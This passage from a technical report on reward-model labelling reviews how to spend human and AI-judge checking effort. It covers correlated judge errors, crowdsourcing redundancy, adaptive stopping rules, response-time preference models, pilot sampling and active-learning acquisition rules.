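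Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much accuracy a panel loses when its judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Methods that weight judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, since the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and a third of the items came from those on which people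 disagreed most. On RewardBench, however, Kohli again found that the nine judges were equivalent to two independent votes.

### How many votes does a crowd need?

The theory of redundancy comes from crowdsourcing, where employers pay strangers a few cents for each answer and some of those strangers guess. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied a simple model of such work. Each task has two possible answers, as a comparison does. Each worker has a fixed probability p of being right, which is the same for every task. Workers do one batch and never return. The quality of the crowd is

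q = average of (2p − 1)²

which is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. Two crowds with the same average accuracy can have different values of q. If every worker is right 70% of the time, q is 0.16. If 40% of workers are always right and the rest toss coins, the average accuracy is still 70%, but q is 0.4. The second crowd is more useful because an employer can work out whom to trust.

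The algorithm does this without any known answers. It gives each task to several workers at random, begins by trusting everyone about equally, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Score each task by adding up its answers, counted as +1 or −1 and multiplied by the current trust in each worker.
2. Update the trust in each worker according to how well their answers match the scores of the tasks they worked on.

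When updating a worker's trust level, the algorithm excludes that worker's own answers from the task scores, so workers can't gain trust by agreeing with themselves. After several rounds, the sign of each task's score determines the verdict.

To reduce the error rate to ε, the algorithm needs a number of answers per task proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε). Karger and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for the worst crowd of a given quality. To see why, suppose a fraction q of workers are always right and the rest guess. With ℓ answers per task, the probability that only guessers saw a given task is (1 − q)^ℓ, and in that case no algorithm can recover the answer. Majority voting can need a number of answers per task proportional to 1/q². If one worker in ten is reliable, that is about ten times as many, ignoring constants.

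The constants in the proof are too loose for planning a budget. For the crowd with q = 0.4, the proof guarantees 99% accuracy only after more than 400 answers per task. In one test, 28 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two colours was closer to a third. The algorithm began to beat majority voting at about eight answers per task, so a developer who collects three votes per comparison would probably gain little from the algorithm.

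Karger and colleagues found that for the worst crowds, an employer who looks at the first answers and sends only the doubtful tasks to more workers cuts the cost by only a constant factor. Two of their assumptions explain why: all tasks are equally hard, so no task needs many more answers than another, and workers never return, so the employer can't send more work to the good ones. The second assumption doesn't hold for AI judges, which a developer can call as often as it likes.

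*Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) drops the first assumption. In its model, even a perfect worker sees a task correctly only with some probability p, and the task's λ is (2p − 1)². λ is 1 when p is 100%, 1/4 when p is 75%, and 1/16 when p is 62.5%. The number of answers a task needs is proportional to 1/λ, so a task that perfect workers see correctly 62.5% of the time needs sixteen times as many answers as one they always see correctly.

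If an employer fixes the number of answers in advance, every task has to get as many as the hardest ones need. An adaptive employer, who adjusts the number to each task, pays only for the average. With equal numbers of the three kinds of task, the average of 1/λ is (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7, compared with 16 for the hardest. In a simulation of 1,800 such tasks, the adaptive scheme reached an error rate of 0.2% with about 180 answers per task, while the fixed scheme needed 360. The saving is larger when hard tasks are rare. If three-quarters of the tasks are easy and the rest are split equally between the other two kinds, the theory predicts that an adaptive employer needs about a fifth as many answers as one who fixes the number.

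This theory doesn't help with shared errors. Khetan and Oh define the correct answer as the one that most of the crowd would give, and Karger and colleagues suggest the same definition to justify one of their assumptions. If most people who skim two patches miss the same bug, the algorithms choose the wrong patch, and more answers only make the result look more certain.

### Stopping when the lead is large enough

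Redundancy is adaptive when the number of votes on a comparison depends on the answers so far. A simple version works like this:

1. Choose a target lead, such as three votes, and a maximum number of votes.
2. Collect quick judgments one at a time, and keep track of how far ahead the leading output is.
3. Stop when the lead reaches the target, and record the leader as the winner.
4. If the comparison reaches the maximum first, record it as a tie or pass it to a more expensive evaluator.

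With independent evaluators who are right 70% of the time, each vote for output A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Each vote for B divides them by the same amount, so the votes affect the odds only through the size of the lead. Starting from even odds, a lead of three votes gives odds of (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a 92.7% chance of being right. Stopping when one output leads by three takes 6.4 votes on average, with no limit on the number of votes. A fixed panel needs eleven votes to reach nearly the same accuracy.

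A maximum number of votes per comparison limits the effort that goes into ambiguous ones. If evaluators are evenly split, it takes nine votes on average for one option to lead by three, and which option wins is arbitrary.

Khetan and Oh's scheme is a version of this rule for workers who arrive in batches. It collects a few answers on every task, computes the trust-weighted scores and settles the tasks whose scores are far enough from zero. The remaining tasks go to new workers, with at least twice as many answers per task at each harder level, and the last round settles the rest. To set the thresholds, the employer needs to know roughly what mix of task difficulties to expect.

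Shared errors cause a stopping rule to collect the fewest votes on the comparisons that most need a deep check. In the example with traps, every vote on a trap is wrong, so the rule always stops after three votes, while the other comparisons take four on average. The final accuracy is just under 80%, compared with the 93% calculated for independent votes.

Several studies from 2026 have tried adaptive stopping on current language models, mostly to measure the models rather than to label training data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeats test items only while the results remain uncertain. On an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions.

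The saving from stopping a vote early depends on how much certainty the stopping rule requires. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tested stopping rules on two small Qwen3.5 models, with 32 multiple-choice questions for each model and a budget of 16 votes per question. Its exact rule stops only when the remaining votes can't change the outcome. With votes cast one at a time, this rule saved 26% of the output tokens for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. Statistical rules can save more but sometimes change the answer. Casting all 16 votes in parallel took less time than any of the rules, so a developer who needs answers quickly may prefer to do that despite the extra tokens.

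For AI judges, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that adaptive repetition matched the accuracy of equal repetition with 81% to 88% fewer calls. The task was to count how many of 100 answers a judge would give the top score more than 75% of the time. The calls were simulated from the judge's own score probabilities. When the adaptive method used a poorly fitting statistical model, intervals meant to contain the true count 90% of the time did so only 13% to 23% of the time. Even when the method works, it can't correct a judge's consistent mistakes.

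A stopping rule can partly account for shared errors if it uses human labels to measure what each new judge adds to those already consulted. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) uses such a rule. When the researchers added four exact copies of an existing judge to the pool, the rule ignored them, whereas a simple vote count would have treated them as four more opinions.

### One vote on many comparisons, or several votes on a few?

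In training, a second vote on one comparison takes effort that could go to a first vote on another. A reward model learns from features that many comparisons share, so it already averages out some of the errors in individual labels. Suppose evaluators who are independently right 70% of the time have fifteen votes to cast on comparisons that all depend on the same feature. If they cast one vote on each of fifteen comparisons, the majority of those votes is right 95% of the time. If they cast three votes on each of five comparisons and keep only the majority verdict for each, the majority of the five verdicts is right 93% of the time, because a 2–1 verdict then counts as much as a 3–0 verdict. Fifteen comparisons also cover more kinds of output than five.

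Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, tested this trade-off for image classifiers. When each image gets only one label, no two workers label the same image, so the usual methods can't be used to estimate who is reliable. The researchers instead trained a classifier on the raw labels, checked how often each worker agreed with its predictions, and retrained it with more weight on labels from workers who seemed reliable.

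They proved an error bound for tasks with two classes and equally reliable workers. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest with one label per example whenever workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The lawyers' two-minute choices are well below that accuracy, and the unaided verdicts on objective Skywork pairs are just below it.

In the experiments, one label per image worked best even with much less accurate workers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers simulated a crowd in which a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest chose at random, so workers were right only 28% of the time on average. One label per image was also best on ImageNet, with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO, another image collection, with 35,000 labels from real workers.

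The result depends partly on how the developer uses the labels. When Khetan and colleagues estimated workers' reliability only from their agreement with each other, going from one label per image to five improved the CIFAR-10 classifier. A team that wants to rely on single labels should therefore record who gave each one and have every evaluator judge enough comparisons for the team to estimate their reliability.

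Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, ran a similar test on language tasks with real annotators, comparing three plans that each used 12,000 labels. The first labelled 12,000 examples once. The second took the majority of three labels on 4,000 examples. The third labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst.

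| Task | 12,000 single labels | 4,000 majority labels | 10,000 single labels, 1,000 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Finding answers in news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

The scores are averages over two or three models. Single labels beat majority labels for every task and model. The advantage of targeted rechecking is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, which was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks and more on the others. Choosing the right examples to recheck still mattered. When Chen and colleagues rechecked 1,000 examples at random, a mid-sized model scored lower on all four tasks than it did with 12,000 single labels.

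These experiments used models far smaller than current ones, but a recent study with human votes supports the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few people's votes predict those of the rest of the panel, using three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. A second extra vote on the same item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. None of these studies trained a reward model on comparisons, so the evidence for spreading the budget in that setting is still indirect.

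Spreading judgments over more comparisons also assumes that new comparisons cost almost nothing to produce. If the outputs are expensive to generate, a second vote on an existing pair may be a better use of the budget. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a related choice, in which an evaluator picks the best of N outputs and the developer trains on comparisons with the winner. The analysis favours a larger N, which takes more effort per training example, when human labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more examples when AI judges make labels cheap.

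Adding more comparisons helps little when their labels are poor. In an experiment on an earlier version of the Skywork data, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small verified set, and the reward model barely improved. After people and AI models had curated the pairs, adding more of them steadily improved the model.

In the worked case, these results count against collecting three one-minute judgments of every comparison. That plan cuts patch comparisons from 1,200 to 400. If errors are independent, it raises label accuracy from 70% to 78%, but the reward model could get most of that gain by averaging over three times as many comparisons. If errors are shared, accuracy rises only to 77%, and most of the remaining mistakes come from traps, which a fourth vote wouldn't fix.

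### Many weak labels or a few strong ones?

Deep checks can remove shared errors, but each one takes as much effort as dozens of skims. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied a similar tradeoff in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model, so its mistakes were systematic, like those of an evaluator who always misses the same kind of bug. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and tested it on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks.

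The best mix changed with the budget. Averaged over three tasks, the results were:

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A budget of $65 buys only 65 correct labels, too few to teach the model the task, so it is better to buy 650 weak ones. At $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, an almost even split of the money. By then the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, and a dollar spent on correct labels improves it more. At $4,097, correct labels alone are enough to train the model, and buying weak ones only leaves less money for correct ones. Mallen and Belrose report that the general pattern was not very sensitive to the price of weak labels.

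Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels drew out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B but were not reliably enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the smallest training set OpenAI's service accepted. If this trend continues, a few strong labels would be the better choice for current models at much lower budgets, at least on tasks they learned in earlier training. But the evidence comes from models released in 2024, and a reward model that has to learn which hidden bugs matter needs more training than a model that can already answer the question.

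Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, derived a condition for when cheap judgments are worth buying at all. In their setting, two AI models predict a value for each item at no cost, such as the politeness of an online request. The team can pay 1 for a preference, which shows which prediction is closer to the truth, or a higher price ρ for the true value, which also reveals the preference. With n_lab true values and n_pre preferences, the budget B requires

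ρ × n_lab + n_pre ≤ B

If the team chooses items at random, it should buy some preferences whenever

ρ > (information gained from a true value) / (information gained from a preference)

where both gains are measured relative to the free predictions. If a true value is four times as informative, preferences are worth buying once true values cost more than four times as much. At the worked case's prices, a skim can be quite uninformative by this standard and still be worth buying.

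The team still needs some true values, because knowing which of two predictions is closer to the truth doesn't tell you how far off either one is. Dong and colleagues prove that, when true values contain information that preferences lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero. They also prove that, with enough data, their method does at least about as well as spending the whole budget on randomly chosen true values, even if the models it uses to plan the purchases are inaccurate.

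The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on 5,512 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 predicting how polite people would find each request. Using both preferences and true values gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than using true values alone, and the intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. But they computed the preferences from the human ratings, so every preference was correct. Actual quick judgments would contain errors, and shared errors would make them less useful than the condition suggests.

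In the worked case's mixed plan, if skims are right 70% of the time, the 50 deep checks correct about 15 of the roughly 180 wrong labels. If the errors follow the example with traps, about ten of those 15 would be shared errors that more skimming could not have exposed. If several of these have the same cause, the team could write an automatic test for it and run it on all 600 skimmed patch comparisons.

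## How can difficulty and cost be known before the check is paid for?

The allocation rules depend on how long a deep check takes, how much verdicts vary and how often a quick judgment is wrong. The team can measure these only by doing the deep checks it is trying to ration, so it has to predict them from signals that take less effort to collect. It can use the length and type of the outputs, disagreement among the first judgments, a model's uncertainty, or the time evaluators take to choose. Length and type predict checking time fairly well, but none of the four signals reliably shows where a quick judgment is wrong.

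### Predicting the cost of a check

Most active-learning research counts labels and assumes they all take equal effort, according to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022). The survey cites Settles and colleagues (2008) for the point that effort varies between examples. Active learning tends to pick difficult and ambiguous examples, which can take longer to label, so halving the number of labels may save much less than half the time. *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2008) measured hours instead of counting labels. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text, active learning reached 96.5% tagging accuracy with 77% fewer hours than random selection.

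A simple formula can be enough to predict checking time. In *Cost-Sensitive Active Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2018), experts marked bleeding on stacks of brain scans, and some stacks took about a thousand times as long as others. The researchers predicted the time t from the length B of the outline and the number M of separate marked areas:

log t = α log B + β log M + γ

They fitted the three constants to 61 timed examples, which they found sufficient. For a new scan, they took B and M from their neural network's predictions, so the formula would underestimate the time for any scan on which the network missed a bleed. A team checking patches could try the same formula with the number of changed lines and changed files.

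Cost predictions can be rough, because the classical rule uses only the square root of cost. If the team in the worked case thought a patch took 30 or 120 minutes to check instead of 60, the variance of the team's estimate would be 2% above the minimum. If the team underestimated the checking time tenfold, the variance would be 27% above the minimum.

The evaluator's state matters too. Annotators may be reluctant to answer when they are tired or the question is complex, as Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*.

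Paying per item could make this worse. At 50 cents per comparison, an evaluator who skims each patch for a minute earns $30 an hour, while one who tests each patch for an hour earns 50 cents an hour. There is little direct evidence of how strongly evaluators respond to this incentive to rush. A team could pay for the predicted time instead, but evaluators could still skim and collect the higher fee unless someone rechecked part of their work.

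### Disagreement and stated confidence

If the first few quick judgments of a comparison disagree, at least one of them must differ from what a deep check would find, so disagreement is a natural reason to run one. However, this method requires at least two judgments per comparison and misses errors that the judgments share, such as the traps in the earlier example.

Disagreement also has causes that a deep check can't fix. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that verdicts can reflect stable preferences, weak ones that depend on context, or no preference at all. In the last case, combining more votes does not reveal a true preference, because there is none.

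People often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chat replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this is the rate expected if a participant had an 80% chance of choosing their usual favourite each time. Verdicts of "slightly better" were less consistent than verdicts of "much better", so the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their models. Asking evaluators how strongly they prefer an output is therefore an easy way to find unstable verdicts. It does not help with a hidden bug, because an evaluator who has missed the bug may feel certain.

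### Response time

Recording how long an evaluator takes to choose costs almost nothing. Psychologists often explain these times with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Let d be the reward difference r(A) − r(B). After time τ, the evidence is

E(τ) = d·τ + random noise

The evaluator chooses A if the evidence reaches +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. A higher threshold a describes a more cautious evaluator. The model gives

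P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2a·d)]

average decision time = a·tanh(a·d)/d, or a² when d = 0

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by 2a. The second shows that decisions are slowest when the outputs are equally good. With a threshold of 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better output | Average decision time |
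|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Response times are most informative when one output is clearly better, because choices then reveal little about how much better it is. Evaluators nearly always choose the better output whether the difference is 2 or 4, but they take half as long when it is 4. Times are less useful for telling a near-tie from a modest difference, because the averages for differences of 0 and 0.5 are close. Individual times also vary so much that one slow choice is weak evidence of a near-tie. For equally good outputs, the standard deviation is about 80% of the average.

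Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this model to train a reward model on choices and times together. Let Y be +1 if the evaluator chose A and −1 if they chose B, and let T be the decision time. With a threshold of 1, the formulas above imply that

d = average of Y / average of T

This suggests estimating the average time t for each pair and then choosing the reward difference d that minimises the average of (Y − d·t)². But any error in t then goes straight into d. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise the average of

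(Y − (T − t)·d₀ − d·t)²

where d₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, which can come from ordinary Bradley-Terry training. If t is too high by a small amount e, the middle term adds e·d₀ and the last term subtracts e·d. These nearly cancel when d₀ is close to d, so a small error in t has almost no effect on the result. This property is called Neyman orthogonality.

The researchers proved that, given enough data, their method has lower variance than training on choices alone when rewards depend linearly on the outputs' features. The advantage grows rapidly with the size of the reward differences, as the table suggests. Their method also did better in experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. The proofs assume that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that the evaluator's threshold and reading time are known, but the researchers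 show that small errors in the assumed reading time have little effect.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make weaker assumptions. Their method uses only the order of response times, and only among comparisons that are similar enough for the order to mean something:

1. Put comparisons into groups, for instance one group per evaluator, because a slow choice for one person may be a normal one for another.
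2. Sort each group from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Train the reward model to favour the chosen output in every comparison and to give larger reward differences to the faster choices.

When a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank is the same as Bradley-Terry training. On simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Another method, which converted response times directly into reward differences, did worse than ignoring the times because it didn't allow for differences in speed between groups.

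Real response times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chat replies, with four verdicts on each pair. They ranked the comparisons by three signals of how strong the preference was, and tested the models on RewardBench 2. Ranking by agreement among the four verdicts raised accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry training and matched its accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by workers' own statements that a preference was clear or slight added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times performed poorly, even though the researchers compared times only within the same worker and between texts of similar length. They suspect that the task obscured the signal, because workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, fill in categories and write justifications.

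Reading time can hide the signal too. At 240 words a minute, an evaluator needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, so a few seconds of hesitation at the end hardly affect the total. Sawarni and colleagues note that studies of images often treat the initial delay as constant, while for language it may depend on the text. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 30 people chose between mobile phone contracts in a laboratory while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. Response times helped to predict preferences there, but a crowd worker at home may take a phone call during a comparison, and the recorded time will include it.

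A more basic weakness of response time as a guide to deep checks is that it measures how close two outputs seem to the evaluator. Someone who skims two patches and misses a serious bug may quickly choose the wrong one, while someone who notices something odd and runs the code will take longer but choose correctly. Sending the slowest choices for a deep check would therefore catch many near-ties and careful judgments but miss errors made quickly because the evaluator overlooked a problem. Response times are better suited to estimating how strong a preference is once the team trusts the verdict.

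### Separating error from lasting disagreement

Disagreement, weak stated preferences and slow choices can all result from error or from ambiguity. Statisticians call uncertainty reducible if more information would remove it, and irreducible otherwise. If 60 of 100 evaluators prefer output A, the team estimates the preference rate at 60%, give or take 5 points. With 10,000 evaluators, the margin shrinks to half a point, but the next evaluator still has about a 40% chance of choosing B.

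*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* compares GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano on 80 prompts from the MT-Bench benchmark. Each model answered every prompt many times, and an AI judge chose between their answers. After 50 answers per prompt, the judge reliably preferred GPT-4o-mini on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1-nano on about 20. Neither model won consistently on the other 37 or so. Because the models' answers vary from run to run, more runs would measure the win rates on those prompts more precisely but would not produce a clear winner.

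A deep check of a training label is justified only if it can reduce the uncertainty about which option is better. Suppose evaluators who skim split evenly on each of 100 pairs of code patches and 100 pairs of poems, and the team uses one skimmer's choice as the label for each pair. If testing shows which patch in each pair is better, 100 hours of testing will correct about 50 labels. If careful readers also split evenly on the poems, 100 hours of careful reading will change about 50 labels too, but another careful reader would agree with the new labels no more often than with the old ones. The team should record those poem pairs as ties or leave them out.

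To tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, the team could give a random sample of disputed comparisons to two careful evaluators working separately. If the two usually agree, the quick judgments were wrong and further deep checks of that kind of comparison are worthwhile. If they disagree about as often as people who skim, further checks would add little. This doubles the work per check, but it is needed only once for each type of comparison. Agreement rates like GDPval's 71% suggest that for some professional work, much of the disagreement would remain after careful checking.

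### The cost of starting without data

The missing numbers usually come from a pilot, a small random sample of deep checks. In the worked case, 20 deep checks of patches would take a fifth of the 100-hour budget and still give imprecise estimates. If two of the 20 skims turned out to be wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1% to 32%. Skims would be well worth the time at a 1% error rate, but they stop being worthwhile above 24.6%.

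When two groups are similarly variable, a split based on a pilot can also be worse than an equal one. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* reports that, if outcomes follow a bell curve, the equal split is better than one based on a pilot of 20 unless one group's standard deviation is at least 43% higher than the other's. With a pilot of 50, the difference must be at least 23%.

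A small pilot can also mislead when verdicts are yes-or-no. If model A wins 90% of chat comparisons, there is a 35% chance that it wins all ten in a pilot. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no further checks to chat. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) measured the loss of precision in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, following the estimates exactly gave an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because some groups occasionally received no further observations. The simple splits that ignored the pilot never had a variance more than 5.6% above the best possible.

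Yamin's alternative moves away from an equal split only as far as the pilot justifies. For two groups, it calculates a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts the midpoints into the usual formula. A small pilot gives wide intervals with similar midpoints, so the split stays nearly equal. In the simulations, this rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than ignoring the pilot, and it captured about half of the possible gain in the most complex design with a pilot of 500. Yamin suggests using about n^(2/3) of n observations for the pilot, or 100 out of 1,000. The team can keep the pilot's verdicts in its final estimate, which recovers part of the effort spent on the pilot.

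A larger sample doesn't help if the team uses it to fit the wrong model of difficulty. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation*, for example, a poorly fitting model's 90% intervals contained the true count only 13% to 23% of the time. The model assumed that a judge's scores for an answer form a single cluster around its underlying quality, but one judge, Gemma-4-31B, sometimes split its scores between the two ends of the scale. The adaptive method concentrated its queries on those uncertain answers, so its intervals narrowed around the wrong result sooner. A more flexible model, with a separate probability for each of the five possible scores, gave intervals that contained the true count in 98% to 100% of runs.

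### When the cheap judge cannot see the problem

An AI judge's uncertainty is the easiest proxy to collect at scale. The judge can state its confidence, or the team can measure its uncertainty from the probability it assigns to each verdict or from how much its answers vary. Researchers also use a reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label. All of these measures depend on what the model detects, so they can't reveal a type of bug that it always misses.

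Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied this problem in a system that monitors the quality of a model's answers. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored every answer, and a stronger one that cost eight times as much, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored a sample. Partway through each run, Li replaced answers on one topic with worse ones that the strong judge had scored low but the cheap judge had scored high, so the drop in quality didn't show up in the cheap judge's scores.

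Li's rule decides how often to call the strong judge from the evidence that the strong judge has already produced:

chance of a strong check = floor + (1 − floor) × (evidence so far / evidence needed for an alarm)

Evidence of a problem with a topic grows when the strong judge's scores fall below their normal level by more than chance would explain. If the minimum chance of a strong check is 10%, a topic halfway to an alarm has a 55% chance of one. The system spent 21% to 28% of what it would have cost to send every answer to the strong judge. A rule that selected answers with cheap scores near the alarm boundary had to spend 87% to 89% of that amount to detect the problem. Another rule, which used the cheap scores to predict where the evidence would grow, never triggered extra checks because the cheap judge's scores were too high.

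When the decline was faint, Li's rule did no better than checking a fixed share of answers at the same cost, and it was slower to raise an alarm. With a floor of only 2%, it missed most declines. Li also cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang (2026) that sampling by uncertainty is no better in the long run than a fixed rate for estimating an average with a cheap judge's help. This is less favourable than the savings Angelopoulos and colleagues measured when errors were concentrated, and is another reason to start with a fixed rate.

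Grouping the answers was necessary to detect a mild decline on one topic. When Li pooled all topics, the system never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the answers.

The strong judge can also change, for instance when a company updates the model behind it. Li therefore had the judge regularly rescore 200 answers with fixed human ratings. Those answers never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries.

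A team checking patches could adapt the same idea by grouping the patches by properties it can see in advance, such as programming language or whether the code handles several users at once, and deeply checking a random share of each group. It would then check a larger share of any group where deep checks often overturned the skims. If it recorded each comparison's chance of being deeply checked, it could still correct its estimates with inverse-probability weighting.

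## Which comparisons teach a reward model most for the effort?

A correct label can still teach a reward model very little, either because the model already predicted the verdict or because many earlier labels turned on the same feature. Active learning tries to buy labels where they will change the model most:

1. Generate a large pool of unlabelled comparisons.
2. Rank them with an acquisition rule, which estimates how much a label on each one would help.
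3. Buy labels for the comparisons at the top of the ranking.
4. Retrain the reward model and start again.

The chosen comparisons no longer represent the whole stream, so a team that also wants to estimate win rates from them has to correct for how it chose them.

### Three kinds of acquisition rule

The simplest rule picks the comparisons with the smallest predicted margin, |r(A) − r(B)|, where the reward model rates both outputs as almost equally likely to be preferred. This takes one reward model and one subtraction per pair. But a predicted tie may reflect either something the model hasn't learned yet or lasting disagreement among evaluators, which more labels can't resolve.

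Disagreement rules try to separate these cases. The team trains several reward models on the same labels, for instance from different random starting points, and picks the comparisons on which their predictions differ most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a version that measures disagreement in bits:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

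Entropy is 1 bit for a 50/50 split and 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split. If four reward models all give output A a 50% chance, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If two of them give it 90% and the other two 10%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A margin rule that used only the average prediction would rank the two comparisons equally.

The third approach, experimental design, asks which set of comparisons would pin down the reward model best. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. Let z be the list of feature differences between outputs A and B, and p the probability that A wins. The Fisher information of one comparison is

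p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

The outer product z zᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature difference times the j-th. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when A wins 90% of the time. Adding p(1 − p) z zᵀ over all labelled comparisons gives H, whose inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

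A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H. With two features, the plausible pairs of weights form an ellipse and this minimises its area, while with more features it minimises the volume of the corresponding ellipsoid. A G-optimal design instead minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward difference.

The determinant is zero if the comparisons leave any direction (a feature or combination of features) unmeasured. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show in a proof that changing the weights along an unmeasured direction can reverse the predicted winner of an unlabelled comparison without altering the predicted probability of any labelled one. A reward model trained only on chat could therefore fit every chat label and still give higher scores to patches that corrupt files.

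A linear reward model needs at least as many comparisons as features to cover every direction and give H a nonzero determinant. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so a linear reward model built on them needs at least 4,096 comparisons. Researchers often keep the determinant above zero by giving every feature a small amount of information at the start.

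Zhao and Jun also criticise the standard designs for looking only at how uncertain a reward difference is and ignoring whether its sign is already clear. Suppose one comparison has a confidence interval for the reward difference running from 2 to 6, and another has one from −0.2 to 0.4. The first interval is much wider, but A is clearly better. The second still leaves the winner in doubt. Their greedy rule picks the comparison with the largest value of

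half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward difference|

which is 2 − 4 = −2 for the first comparison and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for the second. The potential savings are large. Take 100 comparisons that each depend on a separate feature, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on uncertainty alone needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to find every winner, because it keeps measuring all 100 features almost equally until it has settled the hardest. The greedy rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

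### Adding the cost of a check

None of these rules accounts for the effort of checking a comparison. Dividing each comparison's information by that effort is a natural fix, but it can leave the team with no patch labels.

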